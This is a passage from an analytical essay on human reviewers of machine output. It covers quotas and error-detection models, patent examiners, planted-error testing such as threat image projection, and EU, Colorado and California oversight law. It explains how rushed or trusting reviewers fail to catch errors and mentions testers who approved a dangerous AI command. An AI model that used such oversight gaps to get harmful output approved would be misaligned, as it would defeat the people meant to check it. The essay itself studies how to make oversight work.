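In this model, the error rate does not affect which quota catches the most errors. If 1% of items were wrong instead of 2%, every figure in the last two columns of the table would halve, and the peak would stay at about 400. In reality, the lower error rate would probably also reduce the reviewer's detection rate, through the prevalence effect. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people answer "absent" sooner when targets are rare.

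The error rate does matter if the employer can choose how much reviewing to pay for. *Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy* describes models that weigh the cost of an inspector's time against the cost of errors. For the random search used here, the best time per item is

t = n + s × ln(P × q × V / (s × c))

where q is the error rate, V is what it is worth to catch an error and c is the cost of a second of the reviewer's time. If catching an error is worth £500 and her time costs one penny a second, or £36 an hour, she should spend 186 seconds on each item when 2% are wrong and 144 seconds when 1% are. That is about 135 or 175 items a day, far fewer than 400. A quota of 400 gets the most errors out of one reviewer's day, but at these prices it would be worth hiring more reviewers and letting each of them work more slowly.

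### What the model leaves out

The reviewer in the model searches steadily for seven hours without getting tired, which is an optimistic assumption. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* reports that European Union rules allow airport screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, and adds that little is known about how performance changes over time.

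She also spends the same time on every item, which real reviewers don't have to do. If she can quickly recognise difficult items, she can spend less time on the easy ones and more on those, and catch more errors than the table shows. She will catch fewer if she works faster than her quota requires, as the smear screeners in Indianapolis did.

The model counts only the errors she catches. It leaves out the correct items she wrongly rejects and the time corrections take. At five minutes per correction, fixing 3.9 errors would take about 20 minutes. If 10% of items were wrong, she could find up to 19 errors at the same pace, and fixing them would take more than an hour and a half.

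Most importantly for automation bias, the formula treats a machine's output like any other material to inspect. If a decision aid cut her mean search time from 60 seconds to 30 by highlighting the right passages, she would catch 4.8 errors at 800 items instead of 2.7. But if she trusted the machine and stopped looking after ten seconds, a lower quota would make no difference, because she would not use the extra time.

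### Patent examiners with less time

The calculation depends on people finding fewer faults when they have less time for each item. The best large test of this comes from the US Patent Office, where examiners get 10% to 15% less time per application with each promotion. Examiners look for reasons to reject an application, such as an earlier invention that makes the new one obvious. If they can't state a reason, the law requires them to grant the patent. Running out of time therefore leads to approval, as it often does for someone reviewing a machine's output. However, the study did not involve a decision aid.

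Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million decisions, comparing each examiner's record before and after promotions. The time allowed for each application roughly halves between the lowest and highest grades in the study, falling from 45.1 hours to 23.4 for an application in artificial intelligence. In an earlier version of the paper, Frakes and Wasserman (2014) explain that this time allowance works as a quota. Examiners earn up to two credits for each application and can spend longer on some than on others, but the patent office strongly encourages them to meet their credit target every two weeks.

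Examiners' grant rate was 18.6 percentage points higher at the highest grade than at the lowest, or 10.3 points higher after adjustment for years of experience. The office's overall grant rate was 68%. Obviousness rejections also made up a smaller share of all rejections after promotions. These take the most work because the examiner must piece together several earlier documents.

Frakes and Wasserman tested whether the higher grant rate meant that examiners had become better at recognising good inventions. They looked at US patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where patent offices spend more on each application. Patents from examiners at the highest grade were seven percentage points less likely to succeed in both places than those from examiners at the lowest. The foreign decisions are an imperfect standard, but they suggest that some of the extra patents were weak.

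Each promotion cuts examiners' time, but the two highest steps also give them authority to sign off on their own work, which might let them get away with less effort. But grant rates also rose after earlier promotions, which brought no such authority. Grant rates then tended to fall the longer examiners stayed at the same grade, and rose sharply again at the next promotion. Frakes and Wasserman think examiners gradually learn to write better rejections until another cut in time sets them back. A gradual loss of diligence would not produce this pattern, although supervisors may also have informally relaxed their checks after each promotion.

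The results support the premise that less time means less scrutiny, but they do not show that the Patent Office has passed the point where a higher quota catches less in total. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that giving every examiner the longest allowance would lower the grant rate by about 14 points, which implies that about 46% of applications would be rejected. Adding 18.6 points to the remaining 54% gives a grant rate of about 73% for examiners with the shortest allowance, who would therefore reject about 27%. In the time that examiners with the longest allowance need for 100 applications, these examiners handle about 193 and would reject about 53, compared with 46. They would thus reject more applications per hour while also granting more bad patents, which would put them somewhere to the left of the peak in the table.

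A reviewer on the legal scholarship site Jotwell considers the estimated $660 million cost of doubling examination time plausible. The reviewer also notes that the estimates assume the effects of promotion would apply more generally, and asks whether the office could hire enough examiners of similar quality.

### Why a quota draws effort away from checking

In the model, the reviewer always uses all the time she has, but a quota can also give her a reason to use less. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard economic account of this problem. A worker divides her attention between several tasks, some of which her employer can measure better than others. If the tasks compete for her attention, a stronger reward for the measured task draws effort from the unmeasured one.

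Suppose an employer pays the reviewer 10p per item and nothing for finding errors. If she speeds up from 126 seconds per item to 63, her daily pay doubles from £20 to £40, while her detection rate falls from 79% to 49%. The employer sees the extra 200 items at once but may not learn about the missed errors for months, if ever. Raising the rate to 20p per item would only make the faster pace more attractive.

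This helps explain why employers might pay a fixed wage even when they could easily count output, one of the puzzles that *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* addresses. A reviewer on a fixed wage has no financial reason to skimp on checking, though she also has less reason to work quickly. The result depends on the two tasks competing. If careful reading made her faster at later items, a reward for output could also encourage care.

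One remedy is to reward accuracy too, but chance can greatly affect measured accuracy. A reviewer who catches 49% of errors and sees eight errors a day will catch two or fewer on about one day in six by chance alone. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that pay has to allocate risk as well as reward work, and that these aims conflict if workers dislike risk. To measure accuracy, the employer also has to know how many errors there were, and finding them is usually the reason for having a reviewer.

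### Time per item as a warning sign

The time a reviewer spends on each item is easy to record and shows some problems immediately. If non-search time is 20 seconds, nobody can properly check an item in ten seconds. An average can hide such quick approvals, because a reviewer who averages 63 seconds per item might approve nine items in ten seconds each and spend nine minutes on the tenth.

However, fast work is not always careless. Ghylin's screeners who had completed a training programme had learned what to look for. They took 5.7 seconds to identify a bomb correctly, compared with 9.1 seconds for untrained screeners, and were much more accurate.

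The time a reviewer spends on items she passes as correct may be more informative, because she has to decide when to stop looking. Trained screeners spent 8.4 seconds on safe bags that they passed, about 1.5 times as long as they took to identify a bomb. For untrained screeners, the ratio was 1.1. Koller and colleagues interpret a higher ratio as a sign of more thorough searching. If the ratio falls after an employer raises a quota, reviewers may be giving up too soon. But reviewers who know that managers are timing them can leave a document open while they do something else.

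### Planting errors to measure detection

A more direct method is to put known errors into the work and count how many the reviewer catches. Suppose she catches all 30. Her true miss rate could still be close to 10%, because someone who misses one error in ten has a 4% chance of catching 30 in a row. The highest miss rate m that is consistent with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − m)^30 = 0.05

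which gives m = 9.5%. With 100 planted errors, the limit is 3%. Detecting a decline takes even more. To have an 80% chance of noticing that her detection rate has fallen from 90% to 80%, an employer would need about 200 planted errors before the change and 200 after it. At four a day, that is 50 working days for each period. A team of ten could supply the same number in five days, although the result would then describe the team and not any one person.

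Airports have the most experience with this method. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) reports that airports do this with 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows her whether it had inserted one. If so, she inspects the bag again without the inserted image, since the bag might also contain a real weapon.

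According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, airports use the planted images not only for measurement but also to make threats less rare, which should weaken the prevalence effect, and to give screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get. *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from the Swiss security research centre CASRA, describes a study that used planted images to measure screeners' performance, which fell after ten minutes when workload was high.

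Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners had seen over four years at a European airport, to find out how many images it took to tell good screeners from bad ones. For decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which means that real differences between people account for 80% of the variation in scores. This took 214 images per screener on average. In the last six months of the study it took 324, because scores had risen and most screeners were near the top, which made them harder to tell apart. Most screeners (82%) had not seen that many images.

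Screeners with higher scores on the planted images were also more likely to catch real prohibited items in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry the items through security in their bags. But screeners overall caught only 79% of these items, a lower rate than for planted images.

### When reviewers recognise the planted errors

One possible reason for the gap is that planted images can look artificial. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners judged about a third of them unrealistic. Screeners may also remember them. The airport used two libraries of about 1,000 images each, with four views of every object, and replaced at least 10% of the images a year. The average screener saw 345 planted images every six months, so someone who stayed all four years could have seen many of the objects several times. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether scores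 rose because screeners had become more skilled or because they knew the images.

Recognition inflates the score. If a reviewer recognises a share k of the planted errors and catches a share d of the rest, then

measured detection rate = k + (1 − k) × d

The reviewer with 400 items a day catches 49% of real errors. If she recognised 30% of the planted errors as planted, she would score 64% on them. Her score could rise while her checking got worse. At 600 items a day, she would catch only 29% of real errors, but if she had learned to recognise 60% of the planted ones, she would score 72%.

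An employer can make planted errors harder to recognize by retiring those that almost everyone catches and basing new ones on mistakes the machine has made. Outside airports, someone has to remove the planted errors that reviewers miss, or faulty code will end up in a product or a wrong dose in a patient's record.

Covert tests remain necessary even if the planted images are realistic. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever encounter planted threats may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that it contains no planted image. A screener who has noticed something suspicious would then let a real bomb through.

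## Laws on the time and authority of human reviewers

The main laws on human review mostly specify who must review a machine's output and what power the reviewer must have. They do not require employers to test reviewers with planted errors, which can show how much they miss. Few limit the pace of review the way the US cap on smear slides does, so it is often unclear whether an employer could set a quota too fast for proper checking and still obey the law.

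### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is unusual in mentioning automation bias by name. Article 14 applies to high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used to select job applicants, assess creditworthiness or decide on public benefits. A company that develops such a system must design it so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware that they may rely on it too much.

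Awareness does little for someone who has no time to check, and it was only a partial remedy even for Skitka's students.

Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Time could reasonably count as support, but the Act doesn't say so, and the same article preserves an employer's freedom to organise its own resources. An employer could hire qualified reviewers, train them, let them override the system and then give each one 800 items a day. A regulator who objected would have to argue that the quota made the support inadequate.

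No regulator can make that argument yet, because the EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from August that year. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

The developer's instructions may offer a firmer basis for limiting pace. The Act requires developers to describe the oversight measures a system needs, and employers to follow the instructions. If the instructions required at least two minutes per item, a quota of 400 items in a seven-hour day would break them, because it allows 63 seconds per item. However, developers have little commercial reason to specify a minimum that makes their product look slower.

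The Act does set a minimum number of reviewers for one use, the remote identification of people from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The rule sets no minimum time per review, so it could backfire if the employer doesn't hire more staff. Suppose two reviewers share 800 items a day. In the model used for the worked calculation, they catch 49% of the errors if each checks half of the items. If both must check all 800, each has half as long per item and catches 17%. Together they catch about 30%, assuming they miss errors independently.

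### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. Whether the article applies often depends on how much a human reviewer contributed to the decision.

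Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, a company cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies a machine's output without any real influence on the result, the authorities still regard the decision as solely automated.

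Courts have also treated decisions as automated when a person was formally involved. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to banks. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it, even though the bank makes the final choice. In the same year, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. A lower court had accepted that Uber's staff were meaningfully involved, but the appeal court found that their role was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge they had.

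A quota that leaves reviewers time only to accept the output should fail these tests, but a less extreme quota might pass. A reviewer who has 63 seconds for a two-minute check can still read some of the file and sometimes overrule the machine, so her involvement is real even if she misses half of the errors. The person affected by the decision is also unlikely to know how long the review took.

Article 22 can even discourage an employer from choosing the review method that catches more errors. In the worked calculation, one reviewer facing 800 items caught more errors by checking a random 400 than by rushing through them all. If the items were loan refusals, the 400 she skipped would be solely automated decisions, and the lender would need one of Article 22's exceptions to make them. Having her rush through all 800 looks legally safer, although it protects fewer applicants.

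### Guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) recommends that organisations give reviewers sufficient time, stable contracts, fair wages and healthy hours. The document is guidance and expressly offers no legal interpretation, so ignoring it is not in itself illegal for an employer.

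The paper doesn't suggest a number of minutes, because the time people need depends on the judgment they must make. Confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than deciding whether the driver is committing an offence. A single legal minimum for all reviews would therefore be too short for some tasks and too long for others.

Reviewers need more than the authority to override a system, as the Australian government's Robodebt scheme shows. The scheme used automated calculations to demand repayments from welfare recipients, often wrongly. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor, staff had the theoretical power to override the system and understood it well enough to do so, but managers had directed them to put throughput ahead of accuracy. These staff might have satisfied a rule that required only competence and authority.

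More time might not have been enough either. The paper describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals making hiring and lending decisions. Participants were no more likely to follow recommendations from an AI designed to be fair than from one that was not, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. The EDPS concludes that reviewers can use their authority only if they don't fear consequences for overriding the system, a fear that naviHealth's former coordinators also complained of.

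The EDPS recommends regular external audits to examine whether reviewers have enough time and how heavily they depend on the machine. It gives the example of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. An audit found that police officers followed VioGén's recommendations in 95% of cases. This may be a sign of automation bias, but officers who checked every case perfectly would also agree 95% of the time if the system were right that often. To tell the difference, an auditor would have to look at the cases where the system was wrong.

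The paper advises organisations to presume that a system is operating autonomously when reviewers rely heavily on its recommendations, and to supervise it accordingly. Colorado has adopted a related presumption in binding rules.

### Colorado's presumption

In May 2026 Colorado replaced an earlier AI law with one on automated decision-making (Colorado Attorney General, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, including those on jobs, loans, housing and insurance. A tool's output meets this standard if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

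An employer might say that its recruiters saw a candidate's score but made up their own minds. The rules that the attorney general adopted on 19 November put the burden of proof on the employer. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the adopted text. If a tool produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person, and the employer reviews it before or during the decision, the rules presume that it materially influenced the decision. To rebut the presumption, an employer can offer evidence that the person who decided:

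- independently reviewed substantial information other than the tool's output;
- "had the time reasonably necessary" to do so;
- had the authority to conduct that review;
- had enough expertise in the subject.

Evidence that the employer's decision was inconsistent with the output also counts toward rebutting the presumption. In the rules' example, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies because she saw the scores, but she can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. She cannot rebut it if she hires the top-ranked candidate without looking at anything except the scores.

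Reviewers' time therefore counts, though it seems to have been added to the rules late. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), from August, lists four factors for judging whether an output was trivial, including whether the decision-maker saw the primary evidence or only the output, but time is not one of them. A draft described by the law firm Ogletree Deakins also leaves time out of its conditions for rebuttal, which concern independent review, consistency with the other information, authority and understanding.

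Suppose a recruiter has four hours to consider 200 applicants whom a tool has scored, or 72 seconds for each. If reading an application properly takes five minutes, she can read 48 of them. Her employer might rebut the presumption for those 48 but would struggle to do so for the other 152. The employer's own productivity records could be the best evidence against it. Staney, who has worked in recruiting for 20 years, says the industry has tracked how fast recruiters decide but has never tracked how they make their decisions.

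The presumption determines only whether Colorado's law covers the tool, so an employer that fails to rebut it has not broken the law. An employer could set an impossible quota as long as it met the duties that come with coverage. It would have to tell applicants that it uses the tool, send rejected candidates an explanation within 30 days and offer them a human review where this is commercially reasonable.

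Business groups think the presumption applies too broadly. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce to an October draft that applied the presumption when a decision was consistent with the system's output. This would have covered a trained reviewer who reached the same conclusion as the system on independent grounds, so he argued that the draft penalised accuracy and weakened the incentive to conduct human review at all.

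He is right that agreement does not prove influence. Under the adopted wording that Staney quotes, seeing the score is enough to raise the presumption, and disagreeing with the score is now one way to rebut that presumption. Disagreement is also a poor test, because a careful recruiter with an accurate tool will seldom disagree with it, while one who rejects a few recommendations at random will produce evidence of independence without checking anything. The requirement to show an independent review is a better test because it also works when the tool is right.

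When a rejected candidate asks for a human review, the employer must finish it within 45 days, and the reviewer may not use AI to help. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), also proposed protecting reviewers from retaliation and from steering by upper management, and requiring employers to keep review timestamps. An investigator could use the timestamps to see how long a review took, but only for candidates who asked for one. Crenshaw argued that the October version of the review standards was still more prescriptive than the statute, which requires a trained reviewer with the authority to override the decision.

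The August draft also listed cost and the availability of qualified reviewers among the factors that determine whether a review is commercially reasonable. An employer with too few reviewers might therefore cite the shortage as a reason not to offer a review, although it would have to prove its case with specific evidence.

Colorado's law excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review, though some of these can still influence decisions. A recruiter with 72 seconds per applicant may read only an AI-written summary. If the summary omits a candidate's best qualification, she can make an omission error without seeing a score.

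It is not yet clear how strictly Colorado will apply these rules. Staney notes that they were adopted but not yet final in early December, that only the attorney general can enforce the law, and that employers get 60 days to correct a violation. A court order has suspended enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that xAI filed the suit in April against the law's predecessor.

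### Two California rules

California's new privacy regulations, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, create nearly the opposite incentive. They apply to a tool only if a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, a reviewer counts as involved if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

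A business that meets this test is exempt from the rules on automated decisions, so it has good reason to claim that its reviewers do all three. The test does not mention time. A reviewer with five seconds per case could hardly analyse anything, but one who skims each file might qualify, and an outsider would find it hard to prove that she had only skimmed.

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, which covers health insurance review, is stricter about who decides. Since January 2025, an insurer's AI tool may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issue may do so, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

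Signing 50 denials in ten seconds, as a former Cigna doctor described, could not meet that standard if the denials were on medical grounds. But the law sets no minimum time and no maximum caseload, so a doctor who spends two minutes on a file that needs ten has arguably considered it. State law also sets deadlines for insurers' decisions, which protect patients from delay but put more pressure on reviewers if the insurer employs too few.

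The law gives a rushed reviewer a safer default. It restricts denials but lets insurers approve care automatically, so a doctor who has no time to consider a case cannot lawfully deny it. Patent examiners work under a similar default. The rule cannot make a hurried doctor read more carefully, but it should make the insurer pay for care in the cases she doesn't read. This works only if someone can discover that she denied a claim without considering it.

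### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, argues that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that most relied on people to recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which research suggests they cannot do reliably.

The rules do harm by making flawed algorithms seem acceptable. An agency that would hesitate to let such an algorithm decide who gets benefits may adopt it once an official has to approve each result. If the official can't catch the errors, the public still gets flawed decisions, along with false reassurance. The official may also take the blame for a system she did not choose. Green would instead require agencies to justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The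 public could then reject the proposal.

The evidence on reviewers is more varied than his argument might suggest. Snapchat's moderators coped well with faulty explanations, while most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command. Human oversight can work for some tasks and fail badly for others, so a law that merely requires a reviewer will sometimes only appear to protect people.

One reply to Green is that lawmakers could make the duty testable by requiring employers to measure how long a proper check takes and employ enough people to do it. If an employer has 900 decisions a day and each needs four minutes, the checks take 60 hours, which requires nine reviewers working seven hours each. An inspector who found only five reviewers would know that they averaged 140 seconds per decision, and would not have to judge whether their involvement was "meaningful".

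Reviewers who have enough time can still miss errors. The medical students in Lyell's prescribing experiment had no time limit, yet when the alerts were faulty they still prescribed most of the dangerous medicines. An inspection of time and staffing would not have found this problem, so a law would also have to require employers to measure how many errors reviewers catch, for instance by planting some, and to act on the results. That is feasible for drug orders or X-ray images, where experts can agree on what counts as a mistake, but much harder for hiring, where nobody knows for certain which rejected candidate should have got the job.

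Measuring how many planted errors reviewers catch would also put Green's objection into practice. If reviewers with enough time and real authority still miss most of the errors, the agency can no longer cite them as the reason its system is safe to use.
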